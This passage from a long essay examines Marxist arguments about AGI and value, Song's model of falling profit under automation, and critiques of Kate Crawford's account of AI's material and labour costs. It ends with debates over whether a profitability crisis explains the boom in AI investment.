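The argument therefore uses two conditions, a general capacity to work and the need to sell it. Caffentzis's ability to refuse is a third possible condition. They give different results for different kinds of worker:

| | General capacity to work | Sells its labour power | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage worker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Horse | No | No | Hardly |
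| Slave | Yes | No | Yes, at great risk |
| Obedient AGI that a firm owns | Yes | No | No |
| AGI that earns its own upkeep | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

The horse meets none of these criteria, but writers have disagreed even about animals. Adam Smith counted a farmer's working cattle as productive labourers, while Marx did not. In *Humans, Robots and Values*, Cockshott and Renaud (2016) stress that animal work is not universal, which makes generality the important difference between a horse and a ploughman.

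The slave is much harder to classify. In the 1850s an enslaved worker and a hired one could pick the same cotton for the same market. If only people who sell their labour power produce surplus value, the planter's profit had to come from wage workers elsewhere. Marx wavered on this. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, he wrote that plantations producing for the world market were capitalist only in a formal sense, because slavery excludes free wage labour, but that capitalists ran them.

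A Marxist who accepts that slaves created surplus value cannot deny that an AGI could do the same just because somebody owns it. Its obedience would also be an odd reason, since an enslaved worker who never resisted presumably created as much value as one who did. The only remaining reason is that the AGI is not human, but the argument was supposed to show why only humans can create value.

Requiring an AGI to sell its labour power raises a different problem, because two firms can then differ in whether their AGIs produce surplus value even though their output, prices and profits are the same. Suppose one firm owns an AGI that costs £20 a day to run and brings in £100. Another hires a self-owning AGI to do the same work for £20 a day, which the AGI spends on the same electricity and chips. Leaving aside what the first firm paid for its machine, both firms make £80 a day. On Kjøsen's conditions,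 only the second firm's AGI produces surplus value. Firms would also have little reason to free an AGI they could own.

Kjøsen's argument thus depends mainly on the need to sell one's labour power. Generality makes an AGI a possible worker, but it does not determine whether the AGI creates value or only cheapens production. If creating value requires this sale, capitalism without people would require a change in the law of persons; otherwise, a sufficiently general machine in a company's own data centre would be enough.

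An AGI's labour would also be hard to measure in hours. If a firm runs a thousand copies of one system, each at fifty times human speed, it is unclear whether an hour of running them counts as one hour of labour, a thousand or fifty thousand. Marx had a similar problem with skilled work, which he treated as a multiple of simple work. But an AGI, unlike a person, could be copied, and competition among the copies would push its wage down to the cost of running it.

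### A model of the approach to full automation

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, works out mathematically what the orthodox premises imply as automation approaches completion. In Song's model, AGI capability A grows exponentially over time, and two things follow from its level:

q = 1 − e^(−βA)  and  m = m₀e^(−γA)

Here q is the share of tasks that AGI could do, which approaches 100%, and m is the cost of replacing one unit of labour, which falls towards zero. β and γ set how fast q and m change.

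Firms do not immediately automate everything they could. The share they have actually replaced, α, changes at the rate

dα/dt = λ(q − α)G

so adoption is faster when there is a larger gap between what is possible and what firms have done. λ sets the general speed. G works like a gradual switch that depends on cost: it is close to 0 while AGI costs much more than the wage w, reaches one half when the costs are equal, and approaches 1 as AGI becomes cheap.

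If L is the total quantity of tasks, people still do (1 − α)L of them. Song assumes that only this part produces surplus value, at a rate of exploitation e. The rate of profit is therefore

r = ew(1 − α)L / [c₀ + mαL + w(1 − α)L]

where c₀ is the value of the machinery and buildings that firms already had. With the other quantities held constant, a rise in α always lowers r, even if AGI costs less than the workers it replaces. An individual firm may still gain from automating, for the reasons Marx gave.

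Song illustrates this with invented numbers. The labour field, L, grows by 1% per unit of time, and each unit of wages yields 1.2 units of surplus value.

| Time | Tasks AGI could do | Tasks it has taken over | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% | 86% |
| 31.2 (AGI costs the same as wages) | 90% | 16% | 78% |
| 39.7 | 99% | 88% | 25% |
| 49.0 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 5% |

Firms take about nine units of time to catch up with what the technology can do. At first the rate of profit rises to 92%, because the supply of work grows before much automation begins.

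New kinds of work can keep human labour from shrinking, but this gets harder as automation advances. When AGI does 20% of tasks, automating one more percentage point in a year removes 1/80 of the remaining human work, so the labour field has to grow by 1.25% to make up for it. When AGI does 90%, the same step removes a tenth of the remaining work, and the field has to grow by 10%.

Separating technical capacity from adoption is useful whatever one thinks of Marx. But the fall in profit comes from the assumption that AGI transfers value without creating any, which Song states openly but never defends. If AGI created even a little surplus value per task, total surplus value would not fall to zero. The reference list includes Keynes and many economists of automation but nothing by Marx.

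Song also holds c₀ at 40 throughout. In Marx's theory, a machine is worth only the labour it would now take to replace it, which is very little if AGI builds the machines. If c₀ had fallen to 1 by the last row of the table, the rate of profit there would be about 54% instead of 5%. At complete automation, the labour in machines disappears along with the labour of workers, so the formula tends towards zero divided by zero. The premises imply that total surplus value vanishes, but not, by themselves, that the rate of profit does.

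### Corn can be exploited too

Critics have long asked why Marx treated labour differently from every other input. The economist Steve Keen considers the distinction arbitrary, according to *A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (2022), a reader's letter in Cosmonaut. Wright's critic in Cosmonaut accuses Marx of applying a double standard, because he holds that a machine can add no more value than it cost but that a worker can add more than the wage.

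Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis in 1981, and John Roemer in *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982), expressed this objection mathematically in what is now known as the generalised commodity exploitation theorem. For example, suppose an economy produces only corn. Growing 10 units takes 4 units of seed and 10 hours of labour, and the workers' wages buy 3 units. The owner keeps the other 3.

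Marx would measure this in hours of labour. The workers' 10 hours produce 6 units beyond those needed to replace the seed, so each unit embodies 1 hour and 40 minutes of labour, and the wage of 3 units embodies 5 hours. The workers give 10 hours and get back 5, so by Marx's measure they are exploited.

But one can just as well count in corn as in labour. Producing 10 units of corn uses up 7, 4 as seed and 3 as the workers' food. Each unit therefore embodies only 0.7 of a unit of corn, so corn is "exploited" in the same sense as labour. The theorem extends this to economies with many goods: for any input that production generally depends on, such as oil or steel, profits are positive exactly when that input is exploited in this way. The arithmetic shows that the economy produces more than it uses up, but not that labour, rather than another input, is the source of the surplus.

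If an AGI replaces the farm workers and runs on 3 units of corn, burned to make electricity, the farm still uses 7 units to grow 10 and the owner keeps 3. Surplus value is zero, because nobody works, but the owner can eat the extra corn or use it to expand the farm.

A Marxist can answer that the extra corn is wealth, meaning useful things, but that value is a relation between people. Prices in a market economy coordinate the work of people who otherwise have little contact, while corn cannot make contracts and has no interest in how its owner uses it. Bowles and Gintis also thought labour was special, because an employer who has hired someone for a day must still get them to work, and how much they do depends on supervision and the worker's resistance. The theorem takes the amount of work as given, as it does the amount of seed.

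These are good reasons to treat the exploitation of people as a moral and political matter and the "exploitation" of corn as a figure of speech, but they do not show that an owner's income would disappear along with the workers. Wright calls the appeal to social relations dogmatic because it repeats Marx's definition when the question is whether that definition explains profit. If value is defined as a relation between people at work, full automation would end value by definition, but the farmer would still have 3 units of corn.

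Milanovic also doubts that an economy without wages could sell its output. But as a reader pointed out beneath the essay, the Polish economist Michał Kalecki had shown that capitalists can sustain profits through their own spending on investment and consumption. The automated farm therefore needs no customer other than its owner.

### What remains without the labour theory of value

Much of Marx's account of automation, including his explanations of when firms buy machines and how they use them against strikers, does not depend on his theory of value.

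A theory of exploitation can also survive, in a different form. Roemer proposed that a group is exploited if it would be better off, and the rest of society worse off, if it withdrew with its equal share of society's productive property. Suppose one person in a group of ten owns the automated farm and gets all 3 units of corn, while the other nine get nothing. Nobody is working, so nobody can be underpaid for their work. But with equal shares of the farm, each person would get 0.3 units, so the nine would gain and the owner would lose. By Roemer's test, the nine are therefore still exploited, because of who owns the farm.

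*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reaches a related conclusion without relying on Marx. If machines do most of the work, the labour in a product becomes a poor guide to its worth, and wages stop being a reliable way to distribute output. Ruan expects energy, land, minerals and computing infrastructure to remain scarce. If any firm could cheaply copy an AGI, competition might well reduce the profit from the software, and the owners of these scarce resources would collect much of the gain.

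The forecast that capitalism must destroy its own source of profit by automating depends on the labour theory of value. Without it, owners could keep getting richer after they stopped employing anyone, and the AGI would not have to become a legal person first. Song recommends slower adoption and wage subsidies, partly to sustain surplus value. These measures might not be necessary to protect profits, though displaced workers would still need the money.

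## What does Crawford's account of AI's materials and labour show?

Kate Crawford studies the energy, land and minerals that Ruan expects to stay scarce after AGI, and the low-paid work that AI systems depend on. In *Anatomy of an AI System*, Crawford and Joler begin with a woman asking an Amazon Echo to turn on the hall lights, then work backwards through everything the Echo needs in order to do this.

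Their map follows the speaker from the mine to the waste dump. At each stage, workers use tools to turn a resource into a product, which is the resource for the next stage. Ore becomes metal, metal becomes components, and components become an Echo. The owner's spoken commands also enter the chain as data that helps to train Amazon's software. Even large companies find such chains hard to trace. Intel, with more than 19,000 suppliers, needed over four years to make sure that its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo.

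The map also compares incomes. A child earning a dollar a day in a Congolese cobalt mine would need more than 700,000 years to earn the $275 million that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, gained on an average day in early 2018. But Bezos's gain came mostly from the rising price of his Amazon shares. Marxists call shares fictitious capital, meaning claims on future income whose price can diverge from actual profits. The comparison shows how unequal wealth is, but it does not measure the surplus value taken from the child.

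In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021) extended the method from one device to the whole industry. She visited lithium ponds in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where staff on ten-hour shifts could spend only fifteen minutes off task. Other chapters cover the photographs and text that companies collect for training, the categories developers sort people into, software that supposedly reads emotions from faces, and how armies and police use AI.

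### "Neither artificial nor intelligent"

The book's best-known claim is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". Crawford says it is not artificial because it consists of natural resources, fuel, infrastructure and human work. She says it is not intelligent because AI systems cannot discern anything without extensive training on large datasets, or rules and rewards that people set in advance.

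"Artificial" normally means made by people, so a bridge is artificial even though it takes steel and labour to build. Crawford is really denying that AI is immaterial, and she is right about that. Her claim that AI is not intelligent depends on what "AI" refers to. She uses the term for a "massive industrial formation" that includes politics, labour, culture and capital, and calls the techniques "machine learning". An industry isn't intelligent in the way a person is. Whether a trained model is intelligent is a separate question, and its need for training doesn't settle it, since people need years of training too.

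Her opening story suggests a better test. Clever Hans was a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that questioners slightly changed their posture and expression when Hans reached the right number, which cued him to stop. One clue was that Hans rarely succeeded when the questioner did not know the answer. Machine-learning researchers use the story to warn that a model may have learned something other than what they intended.

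In mathematics, current models pass the test that Hans failed. Nobody knew a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, so nobody could have unconsciously cued OpenAI's model with the answer. Models can still rely on misleading cues in other tasks, but if intelligence includes solving problems that nobody has solved, this half of Crawford's claim is badly out of date.

### Minerals and electricity

Crawford calls the lithium mine at Silver Peak, Nevada, a place "where the stuff of AI is made". Most lithium goes into electric cars, though data centres also use lithium batteries for backup power. A Tesla's battery contains almost 900 times as much lithium as a phone's, according to *Anatomy of an AI System*. Crawford's lithium chapter is therefore more informative about cars than about AI. Crawford also wrote that the minerals for computing were "in increasingly short supply". World lithium production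 outside the United States then roughly tripled, from about 82,000 tonnes in 2020 to 240,000 in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey. Mining still pollutes water and displaces people.

Crawford cited a 2015 forecast by two researchers in Sweden that data centres' electricity demand would grow about fifteenfold by 2030. That implied demand of around 3,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (April 2025) put demand in 2024 at 415 TWh, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected 945 TWh for 2030. The older forecast was about three times the agency's projection. Masanet and colleagues had explained in *Science* in 2020 why such forecasts were too high. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres' work grew more than sixfold, but their electricity use rose by only 6% because the equipment became much more efficient.

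Since then, demand has grown faster than efficiency, as Crawford feared. The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in December 2024 that American data centres had used 176 TWh in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. This was 4.4% of the country's electricity, and the laboratory expected the share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. In Ireland, data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to official statistics.

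The effects on a particular town can be severe even when the national share is small. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre called Colossus that soon needed more power than the local grid could supply. Crawford (2025), in *Eating the Future*, describes the gas generators the company installed near a mostly Black community with high rates of asthma. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) put the power capacity of the computing equipment in its successor, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. Running continuously at that level, the equipment would use about 8.3 TWh a year, enough for more than 750,000 American homes.

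The book's figure for carbon emissions was wrong. Crawford wrote that "running only a single" language model had produced more than 660,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. The estimate, made by Emma Strubell's team in 2019, was for an automated search through thousands of possible network designs, a form of the AutoML that Steinhoff studied. Training one ordinary model produced far less. In 2021 Google researchers calculated that even the search, which Google had carried out, had caused only about 1/88 of the estimated emissions. But models then grew much larger, and Meta estimated that training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 caused 8,930 tonnes of emissions, about thirty times Crawford's figure.

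Some of her more recent figures need similar care. In *Eating the Future*, she writes that AI will use as much electricity by 2030 as Japan does today, but the International Energy Agency's comparison was for all data centres, including those that store email and stream films. She also says each query to a generative model uses at least ten times as much power as a web search. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, slightly less than its old estimate of 0.3 for a search. An AI agent that works on a program for hours uses far more, so the typical request is becoming a poor guide to AI's total electricity use.

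### Water

Data centres use water directly when they cool their machines by evaporation, and indirectly through the power stations that supply them. Berkeley Lab estimated direct use in the United States at 66 billion litres in 2023, up from 21 billion in 2014. The 2023 figure equals roughly 0.1% of what American public water systems supply.

The indirect figures are much less certain. Berkeley Lab's estimate for the United States alone was nearly 800 billion litres, while the International Energy Agency put the total for the world, direct and indirect, at about 560 billion. Much of the difference depends on whether researchers count water that evaporates from hydroelectric reservoirs.

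National totals can hide local shortages, and Crawford's evidence is strongest at the local level. She describes the National Security Agency's data centre in drought-prone Utah, which reportedly needed 1.7 million gallons of water a day. The agency at first refused to release its water records, citing national security. The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, sued to keep Google's water use secret from a newspaper, then gave up and released figures showing that the company had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Crawford's complaint about secrecy has therefore held up better than the global forecasts she cited.

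### What data workers earn

Crawford described "digital pieceworkers" who earn very little for small tasks that make AI systems seem more intelligent than they are. In the best-known case since then, TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling passages about sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour. A Marxist would look for surplus value in the difference, though Sama also had to pay for managers, offices and equipment out of it.

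Later evidence shows that such conditions have continued. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), the labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and recorded more than 60 cases of serious harm to mental health. Data workers in rich countries can be poorly paid too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of those surveyed relied on public assistance. Neither report used a random sample, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk to a union, so the reports show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

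The range of pay has widened considerably since Crawford wrote. The former bankers who build training environments for OpenAI earn at least 75 times as much an hour as the Kenyan workers did. Her claim that AI depends on hidden human labour still holds for language models, but some of that labour is now scarce and well paid, and she says little about that kind.

### Classification and the state

*Atlas of AI* describes systems that learn from labelled examples. Someone draws up a list of categories, workers assign each photograph to one of them, and the model learns to do the same. Crawford argues that such labels are political because they force people into fixed types of race, gender and character. This is a fair description of the image datasets of the 2010s, but it fits language models less well because they learn mostly by predicting unlabelled text. Their developers choose which text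 to remove and which answers to reward, and these choices can introduce the same kind of bias.

Her chapter on emotion recognition has aged well. She argued that a face does not reliably show what a person feels, and that employers and schools should not act as if it did. The European Union has banned emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

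Her chapter on the state also remains relevant. It covers Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017 to search drone videos automatically. More than 3,000 Google employees asked their company to leave the project. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven, now run by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

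### The metabolism of AI

In *Eating the Future*, Crawford draws on Marx's writing on soil. Before industrialisation, human and animal waste went back to the fields as fertiliser. When people moved to the cities, their food took nutrients from the countryside and their waste ended up in streets and rivers, so farmers had to buy fertiliser. The American sociologist John Bellamy Foster later called this break in the cycle a "metabolic rift".

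Crawford compares generative AI to a digestive system. It takes in text and images, uses electricity and water to process them, and puts out "slop", the low-quality synthetic material that now fills social media. Companies then train new models on the slop. Like Pasquinelli, Crawford expects this to cause model collapse, and she says the present arrangement cannot last.

Her comparison reverses Marx's problem, because his soil degrades when waste does not return to it and her models degrade when it does. Her prediction has the same weakness as Pasquinelli's, since developers can keep their human data.

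She gives a better example in the same essay. When an AI system summarises a website, fewer people visit it, and the writers lose the advertising income that paid for their work. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google visits with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. This resembles Marx's exhausted soil, since AI companies take material from publishers without returning what the publishers need to produce more. This practice threatens the supply of news and other recent writing that models still need.

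### Foster's Marxist Crawford

Foster, in turn, praised Crawford in *The Fetishism of AI*, an essay in the May 2026 issue of the American socialist magazine *Monthly Review*. He calls her the foremost figure in "socially mapping AI" and presents her as a materialist and ecological critic of capitalism. The title refers to Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, in which relations between people are mistaken for properties of things. Someone who says "AI will take our jobs", for instance, leaves out the employer who decides to replace the workers.

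Foster has good grounds for this reading, since Crawford draws on Marx's writing about machinery, working time and soil. But she does not rely on the labour theory of value, and her political conclusions are more modest than Foster's. In *Atlas of AI* she calls for a "politics of refusal" and for alliances between movements for labour rights, racial justice and the climate. Foster concludes that society can control AI only through a revolutionary movement towards socialism.

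He sees signs of a better approach in China, where the government requires labels on deepfakes and directs AI towards manufacturing and public services. He admits that Chinese data centres also use vast resources, and Crawford had reported that they got 73% of their power from coal. A socialist government might run fewer data centres or put them to better use, but each chip would still need as much electricity as it did under private ownership.

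Foster also writes that 94% of new American jobs between 2005 and 2015 were in "alternative work", such as temporary and contract jobs. The economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, who produced that estimate in 2016, abandoned it in 2019 and concluded that such work had probably increased only modestly.

### History from above

Pasquinelli objects to a style of writing about technology that he considers common in North American universities. In his reply to Kohlbry, he quotes his own description of it as a history "from above" that studies techniques of control but rarely the people being controlled. His example is the literature on surveillance capitalism. He mentions Crawford only because Kohlbry had praised her work, and points out that she works for Microsoft Research.

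The criticism applies to part of *Atlas of AI*. Crawford does write about workers who protest, including Amazon warehouse staff, but she mainly presents workers as people whom the industry harms or who resist it. Pasquinelli wants to show that workers' knowledge helped to create the machines. The two approaches answer different questions. Crawford's evidence about water contracts and warehouse shifts does not depend on who invented the neural network, and a history of how workers' knowledge entered machines would not show who pays for the electricity. Crawford works at Microsoft, which is a reason to check her evidence but does not make it wrong.

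### Enchanted determinism

Crawford also has a theory of why people lose sight of AI's materials and labour. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's view that modern people had stopped believing in mysterious forces and expected to master everything by calculation. Deep learning is a form of calculation, but its developers cannot fully explain why it works so well, and some of them call it magic or alchemy.

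Campolo and Crawford use the term "enchanted determinism" for talk that treats AI as beyond present scientific understanding yet able to detect reliable patterns in people's identities, feelings and character. They distinguish this from ordinary hype, which hides a product's failures. Enchanted determinism takes hold when a system succeeds, at least by the measure its makers chose. It protects those makers from blame, because they can't be held responsible for a system that nobody understands.

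Their best example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. It was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges were right 61% and 54% of the time. Wang and Kosinski could not say how the network did this, but they suggested that hormones before birth might affect the shape of the face. Researchers at Google and Princeton soon showed that glasses, make-up and camera angle could explain much of the result, so the network's accuracy had made the hormone theory seem better supported than it was.

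The paper is less convincing about games. Campolo and Crawford say that AlphaGo analysed "every possible move", which would be impossible in Go. They also say that it was doing mathematical optimisation, not showing superhuman intelligence. But a program can do mathematical optimisation and still play far better than any human, as AlphaGo's successors do.

In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford applies the idea to hopes and fears about AI in general. In a passage that Foster quotes, she calls the utopian view that AI will solve every problem and the dystopian view that it is the greatest danger "metaphysical twins". She argues that people who hold either view treat the technology as if it had power of its own, apart from the people who build and own it. Her examples of the dystopian view include the fear of a superintelligence that might dominate or destroy humanity. She says such ideas distract people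 from asking whom AI systems serve and what damage they do to the planet.

### Does a material base make fear of AI a distraction?

The evidence that AI has a material base is overwhelming, but it does not show that fear of AI systems themselves is mistaken. Crawford herself compares AI to the Manhattan Project, in which 130,000 people worked in secret on the atomic bomb. Like AI, the bomb depended on mines, factories, government money and workers who could not see the whole project. None of this made the bomb less dangerous, and fear of nuclear war did not come from ignorance of the bomb's material base.

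Crawford could reply that a bomb does not choose its target, so the real danger lies with the people who control it. This is true of any technology that does only what its owners want, but to apply it to AI, she would have to show that AI systems will stay under their owners' control even when they become much more capable. A map of the supply chain cannot show this, because two systems could use the same chips and electricity but differ completely in what they can do and how reliably people can control them.

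In their paper, Crawford and Campolo warn that organisations are using systems whose consequences "even their designers may not fully understand or control". They had courts, hospitals and police forces in mind, but if designers cannot fully control a system that scores defendants, we cannot simply assume that they will control a far more capable one.

The material base might make AI safer in another way. A system that needs a power station, cooling water and scarce chips can be shut down, at least in principle. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through its chips, because they are detectable and come from a very concentrated supply chain. Several of its authors worry about extreme risks from AI, so people can study the supply chain and still fear what it produces. But shutting a system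 down helps only if someone notices the danger in time and is willing to act, which becomes harder once hospitals, banks and armies depend on the system.

Crawford also warns that dystopian thinking "can paralyze us from taking action". It may paralyze some people, but it has moved others to act. Foster approvingly mentions the demand for a pause in AI development. The best-known version of that demand, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked whether we should build "nonhuman minds" that might eventually outnumber and replace us.

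## Does a crisis of profitability explain the money behind AGI?

The data centres that Crawford writes about have become very expensive. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) put their plans for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $205 billion for Alphabet. Together that could come to $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. Some of the equipment will rank advertisements or run other firms' websites, so we cannot count all this money as a bet on AGI.

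Many Marxists think capital is pouring into AI because it cannot earn enough elsewhere. They argue that the rate of profit in ordinary production falls as firms replace workers with machinery, leaving owners with more capital than they can invest at an acceptable profit, a condition Marxists call overaccumulation. AGI seems able to absorb any amount of this capital, since a machine that could do most paid work would have customers in every industry. Share prices then rise on expected profits. Eventually, either those profits fail to arrive and the market crashes, or AI restores profits across the economy and a long upswing begins.

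The step about share prices depends on Marx's idea of fictitious capital. Suppose a share pays £5 a year and investors want a return of 5%, so they will pay £100 for it. If they come to expect £10 a year, the price doubles to £200, although the company has not earned any more. If they go back to expecting £5, the price falls back to £100.

The Marxist economist Michael Roberts (2026), in *Just one big trade*, reports that over the previous three years American investment in computing equipment grew by 11% a year and investment in software by 8%, while all other investment together shrank by 1.6% a year. The technology companies funded the boom first from their own profits, then by investing in each other, then by borrowing, and now by selling shares to the public. Roberts expects the bubble to burst. He thinks AI may eventually raise profits and productivity, at the expense of most working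 people, but that this will take a decade or more.

### How profitable is American business?

The argument depends on ordinary business being unprofitable, and the official figures do not obviously show this. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compares companies' profits, including the interest they pay, with the cost of replacing their buildings, equipment and other produced assets. Its *Returns for Domestic Nonfinancial Business* (2026) gives a return of 10.7% before tax for non-financial corporations in 2024. That is near the top of the range since 1970, which runs from 6.9% to 11.4%, but below the 13.6% reached in the mid-1960s.

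Roberts also used US government data and found that the rate of profit in the non-financial sector fell by 46% between 1945 and 2020, when it reached a 75-year low. The starting date explains part of the contrast, because the years after the Second World War were unusually profitable. The two sources also differ on 2020, when Roberts found a fall of 21% but BEA's return stayed at 9.1%. Roberts says his measure shows the sector's health before government subsidies, which were very large during the pandemic, while BEA's measure of profit includes them. BEA has also revised its data since he wrote.

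Economists also disagree about how to value old equipment. If a machine cost £100 and would now cost £150 to replace, an annual profit of £15 is a return of 15% on the original price but only 10% on the replacement cost. The choice matters most when prices are rising fast. Roberts calculates that the rate of profit across the American economy fell by 23% between 1965 and 1982 using original prices, and by 37% using replacement costs. From 1945 to 2019, however, both methods give a fall of 33%.

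In 2023 Seth Ackerman argued in the American magazine *Jacobin* that the long decline was an illusion. He thought official statisticians underestimated how quickly buildings and machines lose value, and when he used Canadian estimates instead, the American rate of profit soared after 1985. Kliman and Keller, in *Seth Ackerman's Soaring Rate of Profit*, found that it soared because his data switched from American to Canadian estimates in 1985, which made depreciation jump in a single year. With Canadian estimates throughout, the rate of profit is higher but does not soar. They are right about the trend, but if the Canadian estimates are better, which nobody has established, American business has been more profitable all along than the official figures suggest. That would weaken the case for overaccumulation too.

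The averages also hide large differences between industries. According to BEA, the return in durable-goods manufacturing, which includes cars and machinery, fell from 9.8% in 2006 to 6.6% in 2024, while the return in retail rose from 9.0% to 15.3%. The case for a profitability crisis is therefore stronger if "ordinary production" means factories than if it means business in general.

A more serious problem for the theory is that the AI boom began when American companies were unusually profitable. In *Global profits* (June 2026), Roberts reported that the profitability of America's productive sector had fallen sharply through the 2010s but had risen since 2020. Corporate profits in the major economies grew by an average of 7.7% a year in the first half of the 2020s, about twice as fast as in the 2010s. He attributes the American recovery to workers' falling share of income. The BEA's measure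 of return peaked at 11.4% in 2021 and was still 10.9% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Roberts's best reply is that a few companies account for most of the recent growth in profits. He cites an estimate by Brian Green, another Marxist analyst, that around 80% of the increase in American non-financial profits came from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the companies that run the largest data centres. Part of that increase comes from the boom itself. Suppose Microsoft buys $30 billion of chips that cost Nvidia $10 billion to make. Nvidia records a $20 billion profit at once, but if Microsoft spreads the cost over six years, it records an expense of $5 billion in the first year. Their combined profits that year are $15 billion higher, before the chips have earned anything.

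This is hard to reconcile with Roberts's own theory. He argues that profits drive investment and rejects the opposite view, which he traces to Kalecki. Yet in the chip example, investment drives profits, at least for a while. If the companies stopped building, Nvidia's profits would fall at once, while its customers would go on recording the cost of chips they had already bought.

### Declining powers and long waves

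In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026), Scott Timcke adds a theory of international decline from Giovanni Arrighi, an Italian historian of capitalism. Arrighi argued that the Dutch, the British and the Americans each came to dominate the world economy through production and trade. When rivals caught up, the leading power's capitalists moved their money into finance, which Arrighi saw as a sign that its dominance was nearing its end. Timcke notes that finance's share of American corporate profits rose from 10% in 1980 to 40% in 2006. He regards AI investment as a response to the same decline, an attempt by the United States to renew its lead through technology.

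But data centres are a strange example of capital leaving production for finance, because much of the money pays for concrete, chips and power lines. Timcke acknowledges this and says that AI combines physical expansion with financial speculation. That makes the theory hard to test, since either kind of spending would fit it. China also invests in AI, although it is not a declining power. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* (July 2026) puts capital spending in 2025 at $443 billion in the United States and $57 billion in China. Arrighi's theory might help explain the difference in scale, but so would America's larger technology companies and its restrictions on selling chips to China.

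Pasquinelli places AI within the long economic waves that the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev described in the 1920s. Each wave lasted around fifty years and had a period of faster growth and a period of slower growth. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel later argued that an upswing ends for reasons internal to capitalism, such as a falling rate of profit, but that a new one needs a shock from outside, such as a war, a defeat for the unions or the opening of new markets. On this theory, an invention cannot start an upswing by itself, because companies adopt it widely only after something else has made investment profitable again.

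Following Mandel, Pasquinelli reads Marx's formula for the rate of profit as a cycle. AI first replaces workers and lowers the rate. New kinds of work then appear, employers hire more people and the rate recovers, until AI has spread everywhere and profits fall again. This is more flexible than a theory of permanent decline, but there have been only four or five such cycles since the late eighteenth century, too few to establish a pattern. Mandel's list of possible shocks, which also includes migration, changes in consumption and the expansion of credit, is long enough for a historian to find a cause for any upswing after it has happened.

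### A case without Marx's theory of value

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, written in late 2025, the Dutch economist Servaas Storm predicts a crash without using the labour theory of value. He argues that AI companies cannot earn enough from customers, that they are borrowing too much, that nobody can build the planned data centres in time, and that enlarging language models no longer improves them much. He attributes the spending to fear of missing out, not to a shortage of profitable investments elsewhere.

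His argument about revenue begins with the rising cost of a query. A typical business query used fewer than 220 tokens in 2021 and about 22,000 in 2025, because newer models work through a problem at length before they answer. Over roughly the same period, the price of a million tokens fell from $20 to $0.40. By these figures, the cost of a query rose from just under half a cent to just under one cent. Only 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying anything when Storm wrote, though many customers would pay twice as much for a much better answer. Competition also holds prices down. He calculated that a news website using 500 million tokens a month would pay $70 for a model from China's DeepSeek and $3,750 for one from OpenAI.

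Roberts offers some support for the point about construction with a JP Morgan analysis, which found that builders had not yet started on more than 60% of the data-centre capacity due for completion in 2027. OpenAI's proofs of October 2026 refute Storm's technical argument that language models are "incapable of reasoning", as they refute Portella's. Timcke also suggested that progress might be reaching a plateau, citing the disappointing reception of GPT-5 in August 2025. A forecast of a crash can no longer rely on models being unable to improve, though it could still come true if they improve and customers do not pay enough for them.

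New Left Review's *After AI* describes how investors might make money even if AI raises productivity only modestly. AI companies keep prices artificially low until customers have reorganised their work around AI and can no longer afford to leave, then raise them. *Inhuman Power* predicted this dependence. The plan works only if customers have no alternative, but cheap Chinese models provide one.

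### Revenue, debts and the life of a chip

OpenAI and Anthropic were both still losing money in the summer of 2026. Their commitments to buy computing power were far larger than their revenues had been a year earlier. These are the figures that Timcke, Roberts and *Awaiting the Crash?* give:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annual rate of revenue in 2025 | $12 billion | $5 billion |
| Cash burned in 2025 | About $6 billion | $3 billion |
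| Money raised in recent funding rounds, to July 2026 | $122 billion | $95 billion |
| Commitments to buy computing power | $852 billion by the end of 2030 | $330 billion by 2029 |

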